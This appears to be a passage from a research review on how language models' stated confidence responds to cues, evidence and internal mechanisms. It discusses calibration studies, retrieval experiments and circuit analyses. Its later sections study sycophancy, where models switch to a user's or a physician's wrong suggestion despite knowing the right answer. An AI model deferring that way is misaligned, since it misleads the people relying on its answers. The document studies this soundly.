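Zhou and colleagues suggest that this effect comes from the training text. On question-and-answer websites, expressions of doubt are more common in answers, and expressions of certainty are more common in questions. A model that predicts text may therefore treat "I'm certain it's" as a sign that the writer is asking for help. That would be a reasonable inference about the writer, but it wouldn't help much in answering a factual question, such as what the capital of France is.

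The difference was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 82.2% with hedges and 79.3% with expressions of certainty. Later studies have not repeated this test of accuracy. BASIL tested phrases such as "is pretty sure", but in a different situation, where somebody has proposed an answer.

### Phrases in a model's own reasoning

The wording of a model's own reasoning can also act as a cue. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that predict high or low confidence. Seven models reasoned through 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each piece of reasoning, the researchers added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability of the chosen option. They then fitted a regression to predict this probability from how often each phrase of one to five words appears.

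In a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen, "looking", "yes" and "option" were associated with higher confidence, and "consider", "perhaps" and "really stuck" with lower confidence. However, "option perhaps answer" was associated with higher confidence despite containing a hedge. The phrases "km upstream" and "pythagorean theorem" were also associated with lower confidence, probably because they appear in hard mathematics problems and not because they have any influence of their own. Confounding of this kind is a general problem with such regressions.

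To test for cause and effect, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. In a separate run, they told it to use them.

| Model | ECE, no instruction | ECE, avoiding | ECE, using | Accuracy, no instruction | Accuracy, avoiding | Accuracy, using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 62.7% | 63.0% | 61.6% |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
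| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0% | 55.3% | 49.6% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 79.5% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78.3% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27.4% | 50.1% | 29.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66.0% | 65.4% | 24.5% |

Calibration error fell in six of the seven models when they were told to avoid the phrases, but it also fell in five when they were told to use them. The second result weakens the paper's claim that the phrases cause overconfidence, since using them should then have increased the error. Any instruction about wording may disturb a model's reasoning enough to change its calibration.

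Changes in accuracy also make the results hard to interpret. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, avoiding the phrases raised Qwen2.5's mean confidence from about 60% to 71%, and its ECE fell only because its accuracy rose even more.

Another test gives the causal claim better support. The researchers made the phrases less likely while the model was writing, instead of adding an instruction. A mild penalty reduced ECE in several models and generally preserved accuracy. Banning the phrases did not consistently help, and it greatly reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy. Some of these phrases probably affect confidence, but the list also includes phrases that reflect a question's subject and difficulty.

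### When format tells the model something

Tone and layout can legitimately change confidence when they help identify the task. In a list of drug orders, "MS" is more likely to mean morphine sulfate than multiple sclerosis. A playful tone suggests a riddle, so the model should be less confident in the obvious answer than it would be in an exam. When a question comes with four lettered options, the right answer is probably among them.

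Format can also show where text came from, as the chat template does. Models give this information too much weight when they overrate answers that appear in their own turn.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by running many questions in both formats and comparing the change in confidence with the change in accuracy. If solved examples raise both by 5 percentage points, the rise in confidence is justified. If a remark about a toaster raises confidence by 2 points without changing accuracy, the rise is unjustified, whether the model was underconfident before or is overconfident now.

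## Experiments that vary the evidence itself

Tests of cues need to be paired with tests that vary the evidence, because a model whose confidence never changed would pass every test of cues. Confidence should rise when a reliable passage supports an answer and stay the same when the passage is about something else. It should usually fall when reliable passages disagree.

### Source material and hints

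An early positive result came from Kadavath and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it would answer a question correctly. The training used questions without documents. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, a model with 52 billion parameters estimated 18%. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the estimate rose to 78%. Relevant articles also raised the average estimate across a set of trivia questions. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

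The researchers then added hints to school mathematics problems, a type of question not in the training data. The estimate generally rose as they revealed more of a correct solution. Incorrect solutions led to lower estimates than correct ones but still partly misled the model. Hints taken from other problems lowered the estimate.

This ordering is sensible. The 78% is a cautious estimate, since the article's first sentence gives both the state and the year. But P(IK) estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly, so these results don't show how its confidence in a particular answer would change.

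### Scientific claims with and without search

A search tool lets a model find evidence for itself. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested this with statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC labels many of its statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the labels on 300 statements and asked models to predict them.

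Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label for 48.7% of the statements without search and 89.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%. Three college-educated people with no expertise in climate science scored 36.2%.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence limits performance on this task more than reasoning does. But the search may simply have found the answers, because the IPCC reports are online with each label printed right after its statement. Blocking the reports from the search would test this. The task also measures how well a model recovers the scientists' confidence, which is different from the model's confidence in its own answers.

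Longer reasoning didn't have the same benefit. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right label 41.7% of the time with no reasoning, 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. On a numerical scale, its average label was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. With only 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the gain from the small budget could be chance.

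The rise in overconfidence is more convincing because it also appeared in a second dataset, which covers how strongly the evidence links 1,053 substances and other exposures to cancer. In that dataset, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens of reasoning. Both results come from a single model.

### Complete, partial and contradictory passages

To compare several kinds of evidence directly, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, started with questions that came with a supporting passage or worked solution. They removed half of its sentences, added contradictory ones, replaced every sentence with a contradictory one, or substituted the evidence for another question. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions and 200 mathematics problems:

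| Evidence in the prompt | Science: stated confidence | Science: accuracy | Mathematics: stated confidence | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 73% | 92% | 24% |
| Original | 99% | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| Half of the original | 95% | 82% | 96% | 77% |
| Original plus contradictions | 98% | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| Contradictions only | 88% | 68% | 88% | 17% |
| Evidence for another question | 86% | 70% | 89% | 20% |

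Confidence mostly moved in the right direction, but by far too little on mathematics. The original solutions raised accuracy by 73 percentage points and confidence by only 7, because the model was already 92% confident in answers that were right 24% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 responded worse to contradictions. Wrong solutions raised its stated confidence on mathematics from 74% to 93% and lowered its accuracy from 8% to 2%.

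Kim and colleagues argue that models fail to lower their confidence consistently when evidence contradicts them. However, the researchers measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, not in its original answer. A model with good reason to trust the contradicting passage may switch to the passage's answer, and high confidence in that answer would be justified.

Evidence for another question lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 6 points on science and 3 on mathematics, though irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged. Accuracy also fell, by 3 and 5 points, so some drop in confidence was appropriate. The fault is that the irrelevant passage distracted the model. Passages from an entirely different field had less effect on confidence and accuracy.

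In another test, every passage contained the right answer, but some cited stronger evidence than others, such as a controlled experiment rather than a witness. Stronger evidence raised stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers, but not token probability. Accuracy was sometimes higher when the source was less reputable or the passage less detailed, so the extra confidence wasn't always justified.

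### Medical questions

In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 2,206 medical exam questions. They supplied an explanation of the right answer, the same explanation with two unrelated documents, or three unrelated documents alone. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, and the models did not reason before answering.

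The paper reports average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting these averages by accuracy gives the overall confidence in the next table. Each cell shows confidence, then accuracy, for prompts that place the documents between the question and its options.

| Model | No document | Explanation | Explanation and two unrelated documents | Three unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
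| Qwen2.5-72B | 63%, 60% | 84%, 93% | 80%, 90% | 64%, 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61%, 49% | 82%, 89% | 80%, 88% | 58%, 41% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40%, 38% | 52%, 76% | 48%, 70% | 39%, 28% |
| Phi-3.5 | 57%, 52% | 96%, 88% | 95%, 86% | 83%, 39% |

Explanations raised confidence in all four models, though not enough in three of them. Llama 2's accuracy rose by 37 points and its confidence by only 12.

Unrelated documents reduced every model's accuracy. Confidence barely changed in three models, which left them overconfident, and rose by 26 points in Phi-3.5. Ozaki and colleagues cite Phi and Qwen as models that can distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones. The figures for Phi-3.5 don't support this, since three unrelated documents raised its confidence while lowering its accuracy.

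Llama 3.1 70B did even worse when it received the correct explanation. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A failure this large suggests a problem with the prompt format, so we can probably learn little from it about how the model weighs evidence.

### Passages that disagree

Search results often mix a useful page with misleading ones. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined a passage containing the right answer with two others that contradicted it, discussed the same topic without answering the question, or were irrelevant. It measured stated confidence in two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

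Adding contradictory passages to the correct one raised expected calibration error (ECE) by about a third but changed confidence little. Unhelpful passages, whether on the same topic or irrelevant, increased average confidence. They also made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right.

The rise in confidence from unhelpful passages is hard to defend, but the steady confidence under contradiction may be more reasonable than it looks. If passages are independent and equally reliable, confidence on a two-way question should depend only on how many more passages support one answer than the other, so two against one justifies the same confidence as a single passage. The majority was always wrong in this experiment, but the models could not have known that from the count alone. They should still have been less confident if they had reason to suspect that one majority passage copied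 the other, or if their own knowledge favoured the minority.

### One fact out of three

Partial evidence can be risky if a model fills in the rest and presents the result as certain. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) proposes that a single confirmed fact makes this more likely. The experiment used 160 questions that each require three linked facts. For example, to say where the founder of the company that made a certain car was born, a model must identify the company, then the founder, then the birthplace.

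Lathkar gave Claude Sonnet retrieved passages for each question, along with zero to three of the correct intermediate answers, and inferred its confidence from the hedging phrases and density of names in its responses. The main score, PHC, is an AUROC that measures how well this confidence predicts whether a more elaborate search system had given a better answer to the same question. A score above 0.5 means the model tends to sound more confident on questions where the other system did better.

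| Confirmed facts added | PHC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

Lathkar describes the rise from 0.613 to 0.656 as an increase in confident wrong answers, but PHC doesn't measure how often those occur. Lathkar also didn't update the record of which system did better on each question. If a confirmed fact led the model to the right answer, the question still counted as one where the other system had done better.

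The rise may also be due to chance. The reported significance levels compare each score with 0.5, not with the other scores. With 160 questions, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of at least about 0.045, which is as large as the rise. The pattern also varied between models. Claude Haiku's score peaked at two facts, and Llama 3.1 8B's score did not rise at one.

Lathkar then told the model how many of the facts it had and asked it to express uncertainty about the rest. PHC with one fact was 0.118 lower, but this compares GPT-4o using the new prompt with Claude Sonnet using the old one. GPT-4o's wording scored only 0.564 without that instruction, so most of the difference probably comes from the change of model.

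A model should become somewhat more confident when one fact is confirmed. If a question takes three independent steps and the model has a 60% chance of getting each one right, its chance of answering correctly is about 22%. Confirming one step raises this to 36%. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, giving GPT-4o half of a worked solution reduced its ECE on mathematics from 0.684 to 0.186. Partial evidence may still make models overconfident in some cases, but showing this would require measuring accuracy and confidence after each added fact.

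### Training models to use passages better

Liu and colleagues also tried to fix the problems they found by writing three rules for a model that reads retrieved passages: rely on its own knowledge when passages conflict, ignore irrelevant passages, and rely on its own knowledge when no passage helps.

They then had each model write several responses to questions with mixed passages. A response judged whether each passage was useful, then gave an answer and a stated confidence. The researchers kept responses that judged the passages correctly, followed the rules and gave the best match between confidence and correctness. They trained each model on about 2,000 of its own responses. These are averages over four sets of questions:

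| Model | ECE, original | ECE, rules in prompt | ECE, after training | AUROC, original | AUROC, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.723 |

Average ECE fell from 0.405 to 0.296, and from 0.492 to 0.300 with passages from a real search system. Putting the rules in the prompt gave part of the reduction without training, but in three models it made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training on the answers and confidence figures alone left average ECE unchanged, so the written judgements about passages seem to matter. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in three of the four models.

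An ECE near 0.3 is still poor. The rule about conflict also has a serious drawback. If a model sets aside all the evidence whenever two passages disagree, anyone can stop it from using a correct page by planting a false one. Weighing the passages by reliability would avoid this.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, instead reward models for matching their confidence to their accuracy, and allow them to answer "I don't know". Confidence c is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The rewards for answering are

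right answer: 1 − 0.5 × (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −1 − 0.5 × c²

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 therefore scores −1.41, compared with −1.05 at 0.3. The reward for declining to answer ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If it made four attempts and all were wrong, declining earns 0.47.

The researchers trained two models on questions with five retrieved passages each. Each cell in the next table gives the figure before training, then the figure after it. The share of questions answered is calculated from the paper's other figures, using the prompted model as the baseline.

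| Model and questions | ECE | Accuracy when it answered | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.318, 0.193 | 43%, 69% | 64%, 39% |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.147, 0.133 | 68%, 80% | 75%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.433, 0.348 | 39%, 57% | 52%, 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.444, 0.266 | 43%, 56% | 80%, 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.239, 0.172 | 69%, 80% | 83%, 79% |
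| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.513, 0.338 | 43%, 59% | 60%, 45% |

The ECE figures cover only the questions a model answered, and the models usually answered fewer after training. Llama's improvement on Natural Questions is still useful because it answered about 27% of all the questions correctly both before and after training, while its wrong answers fell from 37% to 12%.

However, the models may not have become less confident. By the earlier estimate of mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE), Llama's confidence rose from 75% to 88% on the Natural Questions it answered, and also rose on the other two datasets. Its ECE fell because its accuracy rose even more.

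### Which web pages convince a model

Most of the passages in these experiments address questions with a known right answer. On disputed questions, a model has to choose between pages that argue for different answers. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that answer yes or no to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models one paragraph for each side and counted how often the models chose each paragraph's answer.

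For the models of that time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, relevance to the question mattered far more than style. Adding a line saying the text was about the question substantially raised a paragraph's win rate. Adding scientific references, more information or a confident tone had little effect or made the paragraph less convincing.

Wan and colleagues see this as a gap between models and people, who do consider references and tone. But ignoring an easily faked reference can be sensible. The effect of the added line is harder to defend, because the line gives no reason to believe either answer. The models' ratings of how convincing a single paragraph was also had little correlation with its win rate, so the ratings were a poor measure of the models' preferences.

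These results measure choices, so they don't reveal how confident the models were. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the study also can't show whether relevance led the models to correct ones.

### Varying evidence and cues together

Separate tests of evidence and cues can't show whether a title still influences a model once it has good evidence. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) gives one reason to suspect that models don't separate the two. It reports experiments that changed the internal state of Qwen and Llama models along a direction derived from authoritative wording. The change also made the models follow the prompt more when the cue was a credible source, cited evidence or a consensus. The tests used a simple task about colours, so the overlap may not extend to factual questions.

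*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) uses invented scenarios in which two sources disagree about a fact, such as an item's location. Within the same scenarios, the researchers varied the sources' past accuracy, whether a report fully identified the item, and whether reports came from separate observations. They measured how many percentage points each change moved the models' choices. For past accuracy, they measured the effect of swapping the two sources' records.

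| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Effect of past accuracy | Effect of evidence quality | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

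All six models could identify the source with the better record, but they differed greatly in whether they used the record when choosing. It had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices, while GPT-6 Sol always switched to the source with the better record. When a trusted record settled the question, all six gave the right answer at least 97% of the time.

Evidence quality had a small effect in every model tested, at most 15.1 points. The models may still have taken it into account, since a model's confidence can fall from 95% to 60% without changing its choice. Zhang and colleagues also found that instructions can teach models to use a source's past accuracy. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, adding a principle for weighing evidence to an organised list of the facts increased the effect of past accuracy by 39 and 47 points.

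Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, varied the quality of an argument and, independently, the label for its author. They showed 505 people and three models sound and fallacious news comments, which were labelled as written by a human, an AI or both, or had no label. The people and models rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5.

| Rater | Sound comments | Fallacious comments |
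|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 |
| People | 3.84 | 2.40 with no label, 3.35 with "human" |

The models' ratings depended on the argument and hardly at all on the label. This is the right response to an argument that the reader can check. People were much more lenient toward fallacies when they thought a human had written them. The models' stated confidence in their ratings was high whether or not the comment contained a fallacy. But labeling a comment as human-written doesn't imply any expertise, so the result may not apply to a physician's title.

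Neither experiment measures how probable a model considers a disputed claim as both the evidence and a cue change. No published study appears to have done this. A simple version would need two passages and two speakers. Suppose an astronomer who is right 80% of the time or a student who is right 55% of the time says that Jupiter has a shorter day than Saturn. The prompt also includes a passage about the planets' moons or a trusted passage with their rotation times. If both speakers based their opinions on those same rotation times, the correct confidence in Jupiter would be:

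| Passage | Student says Jupiter | Astronomer says Jupiter |
|---|---|---|
| Moons | 55% | 80% |
| Rotation times | 99% | 99% |

Changing the speaker should shift the log-odds by 1.19 when the passage is about moons and by 0 when it gives the rotation times. A model that adds the same amount for the astronomer in both rows is counting the measurements twice. A model that stays at 55% throughout would appear unaffected by titles, but the second row would show that it also ignores evidence. The speaker and the passage should favour the wrong answer in half of the questions, to rule out a general increase in confidence.

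## Studies of what happens inside the model

The experiments described so far changed the prompt and measured the resulting answer or rating. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine what happens in between. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, which hold information the model has extracted from the text up to that point. Researchers can test which activations affect confidence by changing some of them and letting the rest of the model run as usual.

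### Where a confidence rating comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated whether a model works out its stated confidence only when asked for it, or assesses each answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves that assessment later. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence phrases.

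The line break matters because its activations can depend only on the text before it, not on the later request for a rating. If those activations still control the rating, the model must have assessed its answer before the request.

The first test used steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations at one token. The researchers averaged the activations for 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated highly, did the same for 25 that it had rated poorly, and treated the difference between the two averages as a direction for confidence. Adding it at the line break raised ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon where the model gives its rating, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer, which produces the answer's first word.

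Patching means copying activations from one run of the model into another. The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which lowered high confidence ratings to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

These activations might represent the answer's content rather than its rating, so the researchers swapped line-break activations between different questions to rule this out. Swapping in activations from a low-rated answer lowered a high rating, and the reverse swap raised a low one. Both changes were larger than those caused by swapping activations between answers with similar ratings.

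Attention blocking, which stops one token from taking information from another, showed that in a short prompt the final colon relies more on the line break than on direct access to the question and answer. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an unimportant token did, while stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%. In the full prompt, blocking the connection between the colon and the line break had no effect, probably because the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between can pass the information along.

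Another, more convincing test with the full prompt prevented all later tokens from reading the answer's last token. This changed 50% of ratings, but only 20% when the line break could still read it. So the line break gathers information from the answer and passes it to the place where the model gives its rating. The partial effects suggest this is the main route but not the only one.

Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers, also gave similar results in the patching and swap tests. Disabling Magistral's line break did not change its ratings, possibly because its written reasoning held the same information.

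### What the stored signal contains

Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, instead of just reading off its token probabilities.

The extra information at the line break helps predict Gemma's stated confidence, but it doesn't necessarily make that confidence more accurate, and part of it may be bias. Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for token probability.

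In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same signal helps Gemma detect its mistakes. When asked to check its own answers, Gemma accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, token probability didn't predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence did (0.74), and activations at the line break did so more accurately (0.96).

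When Gemma changed a wrong answer, those activations also weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right (0.61). Its stated confidence was close to chance (0.52), so the activations contain some information about correctness that the stated confidence leaves out.

After the researchers obscured the answer, restoring the line break recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to detect errors. But disabling the line break alone had no effect, because the answer's last token also carries the signal. Deleting one of two copies of a claim from a prompt is similarly misleading, because the remaining copy can hide the claim's effect.

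### The overconfidence circuit

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that inflates stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

They needed a measure that responds to small changes inside the model, so they used logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities:

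score = mean logit of (70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99) − mean logit of (0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30)

The score uses the logit of each number's first token. When two logits differ by 2, one token is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the other, so a score of 2 means that the high numbers are typically 7.4 times as probable as the low ones. Changes in this score correlated well with changes in the stated rating (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama).

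The researchers then replaced wrong answers with the true ones, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They kept the cases where the model had been confident and the true answer sharply lowered the score. They compared activations between the two versions to estimate how much each part of the model contributed to the difference.

For Qwen on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the top ten parts were one attention head and nine MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. All but one of the ten were in the last third of the model, and eight also ranked in the top ten on both of the other datasets. Zhao and colleagues call the circuit compact, though it includes a quarter of the model's 36 MLP blocks.

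It seems odd that a true answer would lower confidence. A control experiment helps to explain it. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", Qwen had answered "architect". The last column gives the average over all the questions tested:

| Kind of replacement | Example | Mean change in score |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 |
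| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Any replacement lowered the score by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit makes the model confident in what it said, largely regardless of whether it is true.

That may be too broad, because they had selected cases in which the true answer lowered confidence. In such cases the model probably hasn't learned the true answer, so it has no basis for ranking "politician" above "priest". In cases where the true answer raised confidence, they found an entirely different top ten. Other parts of the model may therefore respond to whether an answer is true.

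### Better calibration or lower ratings

To correct the overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the original and replaced answers. They then subtracted a fraction of it from the top ten parts whenever the model rated an answer. These are results on PopQA:

| Model | Fraction subtracted | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
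| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

Calibration improved greatly, but in a model this overconfident, lowering every rating would also improve calibration. The paper reports no AUROC, so the Brier score is the best available evidence of whether the ratings still separate right answers from wrong ones.

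Qwen's mean rating was about 66%. If it was overconfident at every level, its accuracy was about 17%, which is the mean rating minus the ECE. Rating every answer at 17% would produce an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.141. The steered model's Brier score of 0.130 is only slightly better, so its ratings carry some information about which answers are right, but most of the gain comes from lowering the ratings.

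The Llama results support the same conclusion. Increasing the fraction from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the ECE but raised the Brier score, which suggests that the larger fraction made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart by their confidence.

Platt scaling, a simpler method, did at least as well on calibration. It fits a curve that converts a model's stated ratings into better-calibrated ones, and it reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such methods. Their intervention is more useful as evidence that these parts of the model help cause the high ratings.

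Stated confidence is easy to change on its own. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed stated confidence roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering, on questions about mathematics, trivia and common misconceptions. The models were only rating answers when steered, not solving the problems, so their stated confidence could change without any change in what they knew.

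### Deciding whether to answer

Confidence can also affect what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and got 63.7% right. When the researchers added an option to decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round, measured by rescaled token probability, predicted whether it would decline far better than question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline.

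GPT-4o wasn't very good at choosing which questions to decline. Declining more than half of them raised its accuracy on the rest only to 69.1%. It also followed explicit thresholds loosely. When the researchers told it to answer only if its confidence exceeded 46%, it was as likely to decline as to answer questions on which its confidence was 80%.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence. The share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. They attribute about 67% of the effect to confidence shifting away from declining and toward the real answer options, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision.

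That division is hard to interpret. "Confidence in declining" is the probability of the token for that option, and the model declines when this token is the most probable, so the supposed cause is nearly the same as the decision. The steering direction has a similar weakness, since the researchers built it from the gap between the best answer and declining. The first-round predictions are better evidence because they come from a prompt that had no option to decline.

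Stated confidence also helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probability. This held in all four models tested, although stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. A misleading cue that raises stated confidence may therefore come with a greater willingness to answer when the model should decline.

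### From a cue to the answer

Several studies trace a cue from the prompt to the model's answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the prompt's last token around layer 12, but the model selected an answer only from layer 17 onward. As a control, the researchers swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, and the effect then appeared only at layer 17.

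A small group of attention heads carried the user's opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophantic answers and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?", and some of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer. Disagreement that offers no alternative answer therefore seems to work partly through a different mechanism.

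*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examines the attention heads that select the answer. They mostly copy whichever option they attend to, and persuasive text redirects their attention to another option.

Different cues work through many of the same attention heads. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four cues: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example with the wrong label. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they reset eight heads to their state without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cues had changed, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8%.

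These heads don't seem to account for how reliable a cue is. In one test, the user wrote "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option. Gemma-2-2b chose that option for 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. A rational reasoner would give such a suggestion no weight, or count it slightly against the option.

Writing out its reasoning before answering can make a model less likely to follow a false cue. On arithmetic problems that Tulu-3-8B could solve without a cue, false cues changed its answer to the suggested one 84% of the time when it answered directly and 10% when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 92% to 64%. Reasoning lets the model recompute a sum, but helps less with a fact it has to recall.

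### Whether models represent expertise

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) traced the effect of endorsements from medical students and physicians in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. A physician's wrong suggestion overtook the right answer at a late layer, such as layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers then measured how the physician's hint changed the activations for each question and added that change to a run without the hint, which reproduced 63% to 82% of the wrong answers. Adding the average change over all questions reproduced at most 7%.

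The models therefore don't appear to use one simple "trust this source" signal for every question. But the evidence is mixed, because Mammen and colleagues weakened physicians' influence by subtracting an average direction for expert writing style.

Joswin and colleagues also argue that the hint erases the right answer from the model's activations. They trained a classifier to read the right answer from activations on prompts without a hint. After a successful hint, it mostly read a wrong answer. But this would also happen if those activations represent the answer the model is about to give. In at least one of their examples, the knowledge was still there after the hint, since Gemma correctly worked out a patient's test results and then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them.

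By contrast, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that the user's claimed level of expertise made no difference, but that "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "They believe". Joswin and colleagues point out that the prompts in that paper stated the opinion before the question, while their own put it after the answer options.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end increased agreement with it in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points. Position may therefore explain part of the conflict, but the prompts also differed in whether the expert was the user or someone else.

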